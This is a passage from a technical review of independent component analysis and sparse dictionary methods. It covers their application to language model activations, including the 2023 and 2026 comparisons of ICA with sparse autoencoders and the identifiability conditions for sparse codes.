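The update is easiest to follow with the kurtosis contrast, where g(y) = y³. A factor with weight a in the current projection has weight κa³ after the update, before rescaling. Suppose there are two Laplace factors and w starts 30 degrees from the first, with weights 0.866 and 0.5. Cubing the weights gives 0.650 and 0.125, which puts w 10.9 degrees from the first factor. The next two updates reduce the angle to 0.4 degrees and then to about 0.00002 degrees. If κ is negative, as it is for uniform factors, the weights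 change sign but their sizes follow the same pattern, so the algorithm still works. For two Gaussian factors, both new weights are zero, so the update doesn't define a direction.

Hyvärinen and Oja describe a test of FastICA on brain recordings in which some sources were known. Vigário and colleagues recorded magnetic signals from a person's head on 122 channels. They asked the person to blink, move their eyes sideways and clench their teeth, and placed a digital watch a metre away. FastICA produced separate components for the blinks, the eye movements and the heartbeat, and two for the clenching, apparently from two sets of muscles. The watch appeared as a separate component only after the researchers filtered out slow changes in the signals. This test is a rare case of real data with partly known factors, although blinks and watches are more plausibly independent than the factors in a language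 model.

### Maximum likelihood and infomax

FastICA requires only that the factors differ from a Gaussian. Maximum-likelihood ICA requires the analyst to write down a probability density fᵢ for each factor. It then chooses the unmixing matrix W that makes the observed data most probable, by maximising

Σₜ Σᵢ log fᵢ(wᵢᵀx(t)) + T log |det W|

where t runs over the T activations and wᵢ is row i of W. The first term is large when the components look like typical draws from the assumed densities. The second prevents a trivial solution, since without it W could shrink until every component was near zero, where a peaked density is highest.

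Infomax, which Bell and Sejnowski introduced in 1995, trains a one-layer network to maximise the joint entropy of its outputs, each of which is wᵢᵀx passed through an S-shaped function. If the S-shaped function is the cumulative distribution function of a factor, it turns that factor into a uniform variable between 0 and 1, which has the highest possible entropy on that interval. The joint entropy is highest when the outputs are also independent. Several researchers later proved that infomax is equivalent to maximum likelihood when each S-shaped function is the cumulative distribution function of the assumed density. The choice of S-shaped function is therefore an implicit source prior.

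For both methods, Lee, Girolami and Sejnowski (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis Using an Extended Infomax Algorithm*, give the learning rule

ΔW ∝ (I − φ(u)uᵀ) W

where u = Wx and φ(u) = −f′(u)/f(u), computed separately for each component. In the original infomax algorithm φ(u) = 2 tanh u, which corresponds to a density proportional to 1/cosh²u. This density is symmetric and somewhat heavy-tailed.

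### When the assumed density is wrong

Maximum likelihood can recover the right factors even if the assumed density does not match theirs. Learning stops when E[φ(uᵢ)uⱼ] is zero for every pair of different components and a second condition, which only fixes their scale, is met. If uᵢ and uⱼ are true factors, they are independent and have mean zero, so E[φ(uᵢ)uⱼ] = E[φ(uᵢ)] E[uⱼ] = 0 for any φ. The correct unmixing matrix is therefore a stationary point of the algorithm under almost any assumed density.

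But a resting point may be unstable, depending on the density. For whitened data and components of variance 1, the likelihood under the original infomax density is highest where the mean of log cosh is lowest. In the table above, two Laplace factors have a mean of 0.338 at the true axis and 0.354 at 45 degrees, so the true axis has the higher likelihood even though the assumed density is not Laplace. For two uniform factors, the means are 0.401 at the true axis and 0.385 at 45 degrees, so the mixture has the higher likelihood and the algorithm moves away from the true axis. Bell and Sejnowski had already reported that their algorithm could not separate sources with negative kurtosis.

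According to Hyvärinen and Oja, the assumed density usually only has to match the factors in being super-Gaussian or sub-Gaussian. If the factors are super-Gaussian, the assumed super-Gaussian density can be wrong in the details of its shape, but assuming a super-Gaussian density for sub-Gaussian factors gives completely wrong results.

Lee and colleagues solved this problem by letting the algorithm choose between two densities for each component. Extended infomax uses φ(u) = u + k tanh u, where k is either 1 or −1. With k = 1, the assumed density is proportional to a Gaussian multiplied by 1/cosh u, which is super-Gaussian. With k = −1, it is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, which is sub-Gaussian. The correct solution is stable if k has the same sign as

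E[1/cosh²u] E[u²] − E[u tanh u]

For variables with variance 1, this quantity is about 0.15 for a Laplace distribution, −0.13 for a uniform distribution and exactly 0 for a Gaussian. The algorithm computes it from the current components and sets k to its sign, so the analyst doesn't have to know in advance which factors are heavy-tailed.

In one test, Lee and colleagues mixed ten super-Gaussian sound recordings, and both the original and the extended algorithm separated them. For the three recordings that were close to Gaussian, k switched back and forth during training, which caused small fluctuations in the error. The extended algorithm also separated a harder mixture of 20 sources that included three uniform noise signals and one Gaussian signal.

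### Comparison with unconstrained ICA

Unconstrained ICA assumes that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, but not that they have a particular density, level of sparsity or time course. For example, FastICA with a squared-distance contrast can find both heavy-tailed and flat factors using the same function G. The boundary with maximum likelihood is not sharp. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that if the analyst estimates the densities from the data along with W, maximum likelihood becomes equivalent in practice to minimising mutual information.

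Maximum-likelihood ICA is closer to the sparse methods when it uses a fixed, sharply peaked density. Under a Laplace density with variance 1, the log-likelihood falls by √2|u| for a component with value u. This is an ℓ1 penalty, which Squires and Ravikumar mention as a common way to make sparse autoencoders sparse. If such a method returns components that are usually near zero, this may be partly because its objective favors such components. The same result from unconstrained ICA is better evidence that the sparsity was present in the activations.

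### Which factors a kurtosis contrast favours

Even without an assumed density, a contrast can give some factors more influence than others. Consider a factor that is either on or off, and is on for a fraction p of tokens. After scaling to mean 0 and variance 1, its excess kurtosis is

κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

| Fraction of tokens on which the factor is active | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 995 |
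| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.21 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | −2 |

A kurtosis contrast therefore gives far more weight to rare factors than to common ones. Suppose one factor is active on 1% of tokens and another on half of them. The update multiplies the cube of the rare factor's weight by 95 and the cube of the common factor's weight by −2, so the search converges to the rare factor unless it starts within about 8 degrees of the common one. About 91% of random starting angles lead to the rare factor. If the analyst estimates both components, orthogonalisation still recovers the common factor because it is the only direction left. If the analyst estimates fewer components than there are factors, the common factors are more likely to be missing than the rare ones.

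A binary factor that takes one of its values with probability p ≈ 0.21 has zero excess kurtosis, although it is far from Gaussian. By Comon's theorem, two independent factors of this kind could be identified from unlimited data. But every linear combination of them also has zero excess kurtosis, so an algorithm whose contrast function uses only kurtosis cannot find them.

Log cosh also gives more weight to rare factors, but less strongly than kurtosis does. The mean of log cosh differs from the Gaussian value by about 0.28 for a factor active on 1% of tokens and by about 0.06 for one active on half of them, a ratio of roughly 5 instead of 47. Log cosh misses on/off factors with p between 0.22 and 0.23, where its mean equals the Gaussian value. Adding a measure of asymmetry, such as the average of y³, can detect the factors that either measure misses. At p = 0.21 this average is about 1.4,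 whereas for a Gaussian it is zero.

These results make it harder to claim that ICA has found a network's most important factors. A component may have high excess kurtosis simply because its factor is rare, and we can't tell from a factor's rarity whether the network uses it.

### Dimensions, outliers and sample size

After whitening, the components are perpendicular directions, so there can be at most d of them in d dimensions. If a layer has more factors than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, the mixing is not one-to-one without restrictions on the factor values, and Comon's theorem in this form no longer applies. FastICA will still return up to d components, but some factors must be missing or mixed together. Overcomplete versions of ICA, which estimate more factors than dimensions, need further assumptions. There may instead be fewer non-Gaussian factors than dimensions,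 with Gaussian noise in the rest. The search can then recover the non-Gaussian factors one by one, but the remaining directions have no preferred axes, so any components it returns there are arbitrary.

Outliers can create components that do not correspond to any factor. If the projections of a million tokens onto some direction are Gaussian, changing one value to 100 standard deviations raises the average of y⁴ by about 100. The excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 98, slightly more than for a real factor active on 1% of tokens. The same outlier changes the mean of log cosh by only about 0.0001. Log cosh is much less sensitive to outliers, but they can still distort whitening because variances and covariances involve squares. Language models produce some extremely large activations, and Liu and Han rescaled every activation to length 1 before whitening.

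Too few tokens cause a similar problem, even when the data have no outliers. With 512 Gaussian noise vectors in 512 dimensions, there is almost always a direction whose projection is 1 on a chosen vector and 0 on all the others. After centring and scaling, that projection has an excess kurtosis of 507, although the underlying distribution is Gaussian in every direction. Hyvärinen and Oja call this overlearning and recommend reducing the number of dimensions during whitening to prevent it. Measuring each component's non-Gaussianity again on new tokens also helps, because a direction fitted to a single noise vector should look Gaussian on them.

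A million tokens can contain few examples of a rare factor, even though the total is far more than 512. A factor active on one token in 100,000 appears about ten times in a million tokens, so its estimated direction depends on about ten informative examples. By the formula above, its excess kurtosis is close to 100,000. The factors that score highest on a kurtosis contrast can therefore be the ones with the least data.

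## Independent component analysis on language model activations

ICA has been applied more often to word embeddings than to language model activations. Word embeddings are easier to work with because each token has one fixed vector, regardless of context. According to Liu and Han, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2023) and Musil and Mareček (2024) recovered interpretable components from these vectors. Musil and Mareček used an automated word intruder test. In such tests, a judge sees the words that score highest on a component, plus one word from outside that group, and the component counts as coherent if the judge can identify the added word.

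Liu and Han also fitted ICA to embedding tables, including the 248,320 token vectors of Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In that table, *king* and *queen* share a component labelled "Royal". *Queen* also has a large value on "Woman, Female", but *king* has no large counterpart for men, and its other large components concern the letter K, morphology and common tokens. ICA thus splits the difference between the two words into several parts, whereas the sum *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen* treats it as a single displacement.

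### The 2023 baseline

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs on Pythia-70M with single neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA. They scored 150 components per method by automated labeling. GPT-4 described each component from five text fragments on which it was highly active, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the component's value on each token of ten more fragments, five highly active and five random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual values, so a useless description would score about zero. The first five SAE components in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31.

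The SAEs did much better than every baseline in the early layers, and ICA was the best of the baselines. By layer 4, ICA and the SAE were comparable, and in layer 5, the last layer, the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the test may work less well in late layers, where a component's effect on the output is often easier to describe than the text that activates it.

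An SAE component is zero until its input passes a threshold, whereas an ICA component has some value on every token, which could make SAE components easier to predict. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reran ICA and PCA with only K components allowed to be active on each token, where K was the average number active in the SAE. This explained at most a small part of the gap. Dictionary size didn't explain the gap either, since SAEs with fewer components than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as large ones.

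Because ICA converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues fitted it on about 4 million residual-stream activations, while they trained their SAEs on 5 to 50 million. According to Liu and Han, the 2023 study also used an ordinary CPU version of FastICA, which can fail to converge on language model activations. The study's experiments on whether the model uses the components compared SAEs with PCA but not ICA. The result is therefore evidence that SAE components were easier to label in early layers of one small model, but it shows little about ICA's other properties.

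One of their side results favoured the idea behind ICA. SAE components with higher kurtosis tended to have higher labeling scores, although the correlation was weak (0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table). They reasoned that the combined interference from many other features should be close to Gaussian, so a direction that tracks a real feature should stand out for its heavy tails.

### Getting FastICA to converge

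Liu and Han's *ICA Lens* (June 2026) tests that idea on a larger scale. They sampled a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, at random positions in documents of up to 1,024 tokens, and changed the usual FastICA procedure in three ways.

The first change is row normalisation, which rescales every activation to length 1 so that a few enormous activations don't dominate the covariance. This makes activations that differ only in length identical. It also affects the independence assumption in Comon's theorem. If x = As, the normalised activation is A(s/‖x‖), so the mixing matrix is unchanged but every factor is divided by the activation's length. Independent factors will generally become somewhat dependent, unless the activations all had similar lengths.

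Liu and Han also relaxed the stopping rule. Standard FastICA accepts a fit only when every component's direction has settled, so one oscillating component can cause a whole layer to be rejected. If a fit fails this strict rule, *ICA Lens* accepts it when 95% of the components have settled, and flags the others as unstable. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, this allows a fit in which up to 38 components have not settled. If a layer fails this rule too, the procedure halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16.

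The table gives the number of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers that passed with the full number of components.

| Activations | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, with 95% fallback | Normalised, with 95% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the number of accepted layers rose from 2 to 10. Normalisation accounts for six of the eight extra layers, and the more lenient rule for the other two. The total number of iterations fell by about a fifth, from 3,492 to 2,741.

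These counts measure whether the algorithm converges, and it can converge without finding factors. Nine layers passed with only 1,000 normalised activations, as many as with 100,000. But 1,000 vectors in 768 dimensions is close to the conditions under which ICA finds spiky directions in pure noise. Agreement between random seeds would be a better check, but Liu and Han do not report it. Their stability flags only describe movement within a single run.

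The halving step seems to have affected Gemma the most. Its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, but all 47 of the Gemma residual-stream components in Liu and Han's random sample are numbered below 900. That would be extremely unlikely if most layers had kept all 2,304 components, so many layers probably ended up with 1,152 or 576. When FastICA fits fewer components than there are dimensions, whitening first reduces the data to that smaller number of dimensions, normally those with the most variance. This can remove a rare factor with little variance before FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions.

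### Kurtosis of the fitted directions

To see whether the fitted directions were unusual, Liu and Han projected the normalised activations onto three sets of directions in each layer: 32,768 random ones, the decoder directions of a public SAE, and the ICA directions. In all three models, the random projections were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions had clearly higher excess kurtosis, and the ICA directions had the highest.

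Among the 150 randomly chosen ICA components they list, the median excess kurtosis is about 24 for GPT-2 Small, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen, compared with 3 for a Laplace distribution. An on/off factor would match these medians if it were active on roughly 3–5% of tokens. Individual components range from −1.1 to 298, and the highest value belongs to a GPT-2 component for the word "after".

ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian directions, so it is expected to find them. The near-Gaussian random projections are more informative, because they show that these directions are not common in the activation space. The comparison with SAEs is less fair. For ICA, Liu and Han used the directions that read a component's value from the activation, but for SAEs they used the decoder directions, which write the value back. The two differ when the factors' directions are not orthogonal. In the earlier example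 with *cat* at (2, 1) and *car* at (1, 2), projecting an activation onto *cat*'s own direction gives 5 × *cat* + 4 × *car*. If both factors are Laplace, this projection has an excess kurtosis of about 1.6, although *cat* itself has 3, so even a perfect SAE would look too Gaussian on this measure. Liu and Han make a slightly more cautious claim on the project website than in the paper, writing that ICA directions "typically exceed" SAE ones.

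### Labels for 150 components

High kurtosis does not make a component readable, so Liu and Han sampled 50 components from each model, all of which had converged, and had expert annotators label them. A component's positive and negative values can mean different things, so the annotators labeled only the side with the strongest example. They read the top examples, proposed a label, and then wrote sentences that should and should not activate the component. They revised the label until it held up. These are some of the tests on GPT-2 Small:

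| Working label | Should activate | Score | Should not activate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | The puppy ran *after* the ball. | −22.7 | The puppy ran *through* the ball. | 1.5 |
| Gaming language | … the healers get overwhelmed *by* the damage. | 16.4 | … the team gets overwhelmed *by* the workload. | −0.3 |

The gaming example is the more impressive one, since the italicised token is the same in both sentences and only the context differs.

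Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence (44 for GPT-2 Small, 43 for Gemma and 40 for Qwen). The annotators classified 54 as words, 11 as surface forms, such as a capital letter, 33 as phrases and 20 as sentence-level patterns. Another 25 depended on something broader, such as genre, position in the document or an earlier repetition.

Components with low excess kurtosis were harder to label, as the theory would predict, because ICA's components in near-Gaussian directions should be close to arbitrary. Of the ten components in the published list with excess kurtosis below 2, six had no clear label, three had a low-confidence label, and one had a high-confidence label. Of the other 140, 126 had high-confidence labels. This pattern is some of the best evidence in *ICA Lens* that non-Gaussianity tracks something meaningful, but the annotators' interface displayed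 each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced their confidence.

A second expert audited the 127 high-confidence labels, writing new pairs of sentences for each. The auditor judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none. On a scale from 0 to 10, 112 labels scored at least 8. But the auditor saw the original labels and could propose better ones, so the audit tests whether a label is defensible more than whether another person would have arrived at it. Some revisions also changed the meaning considerably, such as the one from "Scientific research, Citation", which describes a topic, to "scientific reference-title final period", which describes a punctuation mark.

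The 127 also lacks a baseline, because Liu and Han do not report the same human audit for SAE components or random directions. Automated labeling gives fairly high scores even to components from random SAEs and untrained networks. Liu and Han's annotators were stricter than an automated labeler, since they tried to disprove their own labels, but people who may revise a label until it fits could probably find labels for many random directions too. The contrast between near-Gaussian components and the rest of the sample partly makes up for the missing baseline.

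One case study suggests that the labels describe the model's state rather than the annotators' own reading of the text. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a river edge. At GPT-2 Small's embedding layer, all four have identical components. Later in the network, the "bank" in "sitting on the grassy bank" has components for water, place and body movement. The last "bank" is followed by "of earth holding the river in place", so a person reading the whole sentence takes it as a river edge, but its components still include "Department" and "Investment". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it had only the preceding words, which mentioned a bank with counters and vaults and made the financial reading reasonable.

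### How much context a component needs

A method that found only single words would be of limited use, since anyone can search a text for "after". To measure how far components depend on context, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens that the model must read for a component to respond as it does in the full text. They computed it as follows:

1. Find the token on which the component's score is largest in absolute value. Collect all tokens where the score has the same sign and is more than half as large, which usually gives about 20 examples.
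2. For each example, run the model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to 11.
3. Stop at the first length where the component is again among the 15 strongest at the target token, with its original sign. If this never happens, record 11.
4. Average these lengths over the examples.

The "after" component has an ERF of 1, because the word alone activates it. Another GPT-2 component responds when a section header repeats the form of an earlier one, as in "Section 1: Discovery" followed by "Section 2". Its ERF is 7.7, because its activation depends on the earlier header.

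In all three models, most components in the early layers have a small ERF, and later layers contain more components that depend on context. The change is gradual, and even the last layers contain many components for single tokens. The components with the largest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers.

Across components, ERF and excess kurtosis have a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50, depending on the model, so the most non-Gaussian components tend to be local token detectors. Liu and Han suggest this is partly why components with high kurtosis tend to be more interpretable. A component for one word is easy to label because its top examples all contain that word. Rarity probably contributes too, since rare factors have high kurtosis and a particular word is usually much rarer than a topic that lasts for pages. Exceptions include a Qwen component for a memorised string in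 code, which has an excess kurtosis of 184 but did not reappear within 11 tokens.

Liu and Han's definition of ERF may itself produce some of this correlation. All ICA components have variance 1, so a heavy-tailed component reaches much higher scores on its best examples. The "after" component reaches 22 in absolute value. If a short context halved that score, the component would very likely still be among the top 15, whereas a component that peaks at 5 might drop out. Running the model on a short fragment also places the target token at or near the start of the input, where transformers often behave unusually. *Research directions opened by ICA lens*, a list of open problems on the project website, calls ERF a heuristic and proposes testing its robustness under other recovery criteria.

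If the correlation holds up, a researcher who ranks ICA components by kurtosis and inspects the top of the list will see mostly components for words and punctuation. The components for topics, arguments and genres will be further down, where they are harder to tell apart from noise.

### Probing and perturbation

Liu and Han ran two SAEBench tests on two layers of each model. They split each signed ICA component into a positive and a negative half, so that ICA features, like SAE features, were never negative.

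ICA was competitive with public SAEs on sparse probing, averaged over eight datasets. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a method that builds a sparse dictionary with little training. On layer 12 of Gemma, it also beat two small versions of a Matryoshka SAE, whose first components form a usable smaller dictionary.

The comparison with PCA is the cleanest test of the non-Gaussian prior. When ICA keeps all d components, both methods describe the same d-dimensional space, so a classifier using every component would get nearly the same information from either. Any large difference with only a few components must come mainly from the choice of axes. ICA's non-Gaussian axes concentrated information about the topics into fewer components than PCA's axes of greatest variance did.

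The comparison with SAEs is harder to interpret. ICA matched a trained SAE on sparse probing, but SAEs with random decoder directions can do the same. The match is therefore a modest result, although ICA had far fewer components to choose from.

In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), ICA beat the public SAEs when the researchers removed a small or medium number of components. The probe for the intended class lost accuracy quickly and the other probes changed little. When they removed more components, the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better. This is expected at the largest setting, 500 components, because GPT-2 Small has at most 1,536 ICA halves. Removing 500 takes out at least about a third of the ICA basis, but only about 3% of an SAE with 16,000 components. Liu and Han acknowledge Chanin's criticism of TPP and treat their result as one diagnostic among several. They have not shown that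 editing ICA components reliably steers what a model writes. *Research directions opened by ICA lens* lists this as untested and notes that edits depend on how accurately the pseudoinverse turns modified components back into an activation.

### Overlap with SAE directions

ICA and SAEs make different assumptions, so directions that both methods find would be more credible. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction in the same layer that was most similar to it by absolute cosine similarity. The table gives the lowest, median and highest of these similarities among the 50 sampled components of each model.

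| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Some overlap would occur by chance. The closest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with a given component. For a 16,000-component dictionary in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, chance similarity would be about 0.09. The lowest values are no better than chance, but the medians are well above it. The nearest SAE component was also active on the ICA component's strongest example in all six of the median and highest cases, but in none of the three lowest.

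Even so, a median cosine similarity of 0.44 is far from agreement. At that value, only about a fifth of an ICA direction's squared length (0.44² ≈ 0.19) lies along its nearest SAE direction. ICA may be merging several factors, as it must if there are more factors than dimensions. An equal mixture of five orthogonal directions, for example, has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each of them. Or the SAE may have split one factor into several components. Comparing each ICA direction with only its nearest SAE direction can't distinguish these cases, but comparing it with small groups of SAE directions might.

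The two methods also differ in how long their components stay active along a sentence. In one GPT-2 example, ICA components for finance stayed active over several words, from "bank" to "cash", while SAE components mostly peaked on one token or a few.

Liu and Han used the close matches to check public SAE labels. One Gemma SAE component was automatically labeled "positive affirmations and encouragement", while the matching ICA component, with a cosine similarity of 0.73, was labeled "Female-centered narrative". The SAE component's value was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese, 77.0 on the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 on one about a man who likes cars, football and video games. The public label was clearly incomplete, but the new label looks incomplete too, because changing only the person's gender lowered the value by less than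 a quarter, and then changing the hobbies lowered it by a larger amount.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

Liu and Han conclude that earlier work underestimated ICA because of poor implementations. A shortage of data is not enough to explain the weaker result in 2023, since *ICA Lens* used a million activations per layer and Cunningham and colleagues used about four million. Normalisation and better convergence may well have helped, but Liu and Han also changed the language models and the tests. They did not fit ICA to Pythia-70M, and they used human annotators instead of the automated labeling on which SAEs had done better. Both results could be right if SAE components are easier for a language model to describe from a few fragments, while ICA components are just as useful to a classifier. Running the 2023 test on normalised ICA, with and without the new convergence rules, would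 show how much the implementation mattered.

Barez and colleagues review both results in their survey and leave open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or has a lot of room for improvement. They do not rerun the experiments, so the case for ICA still depends on Liu and Han's own fits and annotations. Liu and Han have released both, along with their explorer, so others can audit them fairly easily.

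The strongest practical argument for ICA is that it needs far less data than SAEs. According to Liu and Han, the public SAEs for Gemma 2 each needed 4 to 16 billion training tokens, while ICA used a million activations per layer. It is less clear whether this advantage carries over to large models. The largest models in the study have about two billion parameters. The current software also loads all of a layer's activations into memory, which *Research directions opened by ICA lens* describes as a limitation for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

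A bigger model would still be limited to d components per layer. One proposal on the same list is to fit ICA separately on different collections of text, such as legal documents and computer code, and pool the results. Each collection might reveal directions that are too rare to find in the others. The pooled set could contain more directions than the layer has dimensions, but a linear map could then no longer determine how much of each direction an activation contains.

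## Sparse dictionaries with more factors than dimensions

Estimating more factors than a layer has dimensions requires a stronger assumption than linear ICA makes, usually that only a few factors are active on any token. Let the mixing matrix A, which researchers in this area call a dictionary, have m > d columns, and let k now be the largest number of factors active at once.

### The sparse coding objective

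With more columns than dimensions, infinitely many sets of factor values give the same activation. Sparse coding chooses among them by minimising

½‖x − As‖² + λ Σᵢ |sᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is an ℓ1 penalty. λ sets how much error the analyst accepts in return for a smaller penalty. The columns of A must have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, lengthening the columns and shrinking the factor values in proportion would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

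Suppose three factors have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, with a penalty of 2λ, and also 1.41 times the third, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Sparse coding therefore uses the third factor alone.

The same objective follows from a source prior. If x is As plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, and the factors are independent Laplace variables with variance 1, then the log-probability of s given x is a constant minus

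‖x − As‖²/(2σ²) + √2 Σᵢ |sᵢ|

Multiplying by σ² gives the sparse coding objective with λ = √2σ², so the sparse code is the most probable set of factor values, and noisier data need a larger penalty. The heavy tails are essential because a Gaussian prior would penalise the squares of the factor values. With little noise, the resulting code would represent (1, 1) with the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, making all three factors active.

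A Laplace variable is almost never exactly zero, though. The zeros appear because the method outputs the single most probable code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, instead limit the number of active factors directly, minimising ‖x − As‖ with at most k nonzero values in s. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so people use approximations such as orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). At each step, OMP adds the column most aligned with the part of x still unexplained, then refits all the values.

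### The link to overcomplete ICA

When m = d and there is no noise, the only possible factor values are A⁻¹x, and choosing A to make the data most probable gives maximum-likelihood ICA. When m > d, many sets of values could have produced x, and the likelihood adds them all up:

p(x | A) = ∫ p(x | A, s) p(s) ds

This integral usually has no simple formula. *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) used Laplace priors and approximated the integral with a Gaussian centred on the best code. Many dictionary learning methods are cruder and keep only the best code. They alternate between computing codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes.

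The prior matters more here than in ordinary ICA, where the mixing matrix A is square and an analyst who knows A can compute the factor values without any prior. When A is overcomplete, the prior is needed to determine the factor values on every token, even when A is known.

### One encoder pass instead of an optimisation

Nelson and colleagues trained their SAEs on 512 million tokens, and solving a separate optimisation for each would be slow. An SAE replaces it with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function σ:

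z = σ(W(x − b)),  x̂ = Dz + b

D estimates A, z estimates s, and b is a learned offset. Gradient descent adjusts W, D and b together to make x̂ close to x. Training treats every token as a separate draw, ignoring the order of the text.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they make z sparse. An L1 SAE uses ReLU and adds the ℓ1 penalty to the loss, which corresponds to a Laplace prior restricted to nonnegative values. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero values of z. For example, for a single factor with value 1 and λ = 0.1, the objective ½(1 − z)² + 0.1z is smallest at z = 0.9. Chen, Sheen and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to look for alternatives in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025).

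A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token. Its implicit prior is that every token has the same number of active factors, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. For a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the kB largest values in the whole batch, so one token can use 10 components and another 70, but the analyst still has to choose the average, k.

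An SAE encoder's single pass can miss a code that a solver would find. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three factors in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart and values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The paper's SAE, whose encoder is the transposed mixing matrix, returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation, and no method could recover the original values from the activation alone. But the SAE also misses this sparser code, because interference from the second factor reduces the first output from 0.4 to 0.3, and interference from the first factor reduces the second output from 0.2 to 0.

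### When a sparse code is unique

When A is known, codes with at most k nonzero values are unique exactly when every 2k columns of A are linearly independent. If two different codes of this kind give the same activation, their difference has at most 2k nonzero values and A maps it to zero, so some set of 2k columns is linearly dependent. Conversely, if 2k columns are dependent, splitting the dependency into two halves gives two codes for one activation. Zhou and Klindt (2026) write the condition in *Complete or Sparse* as spark(A) > 2k, where the spark is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns.

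In d dimensions, any d + 1 columns are linearly dependent, so 2k can be at most d. A generic dictionary, one whose columns have no special alignments, reaches this limit. In 768 dimensions, such a dictionary allows k up to 384, however many columns it has. The three directions in the first example have a spark of 3, so only codes with one active factor are unique.

The figure of 384 holds for noise-free activations and unlimited computation. When columns are independent but nearly dependent, a tiny error can greatly change the code. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) therefore requires that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero values. Two codes with at most k nonzero values each that both reconstruct x to within ε then differ by at most 2ε/γ. For 768 random columns in 768 dimensions, γ is typically around 0.001, so a reconstruction error of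 0.01 would allow the codes to differ by about 20.

Guarantees for fast solvers are much stricter. By a standard result, OMP finds every code with k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two columns. The Welch bound, a geometric limit discussed in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026), implies that μ is at least 0.033 for any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. The guarantee therefore cannot extend past k = 15 for a dictionary of that size. For random directions, μ is about 0.19 and the guarantee ends at k = 3.

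These are worst-case limits, and typical codes are easier to recover. Nelson and colleagues planted 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions with 40 active at a time, and OMP recovered nearly identical codes from two separately learned dictionaries. The realistic limit for a language model is probably between 3 and 384 active factors, depending on noise and on which factors occur together.

### When the dictionary is unique

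To learn A as well, an analyst needs the factors to appear in varied combinations. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person sees a tree alone and has to describe it as "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk". Separate words are better only if the two things sometimes appear apart.

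Their uniqueness theorem assumes that every set of k factors occurs together, with enough variety in the factors' values. Under that assumption, no other exact dictionary that meets the γ condition can use fewer active entries on every example, and one with fewer directions must use at least 2k on some examples. There are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 factors from 4,096, so no dataset could contain them all. Weaker theorems in the same paper and elsewhere require less variety but give weaker guarantees.

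### Five sets of assumptions

| Work | Factors | Directions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Independent, nonnegative, almost always zero | No two at an acute angle | An SAE trained only on reconstruction recovers the factors |
| Chen and colleagues | Nonnegative, few active, any two rarely together | Nearly orthogonal | Directions are identifiable up to splitting, and a simplified training method finds them |
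| Nelson and colleagues | Varied combinations and values | Nearly orthogonal among components that are active in the data | Two SAEs with low error have nearly the same directions and codes |
| Zhou and Klindt | At most k active | Spark above 2k | A trained classifier's activations still determine the factors |
| Peng and colleagues | At most k active, any two sometimes apart | The γ condition | A dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common factors |

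Cui and colleagues reach the most pessimistic conclusion, that full recovery is impossible at realistic sparsity. Their examples use directions that are opposite or 120 degrees apart, which interfere severely. Thousands of nearly orthogonal directions in 768 dimensions interfere much less, so the examples are weak evidence about that case.

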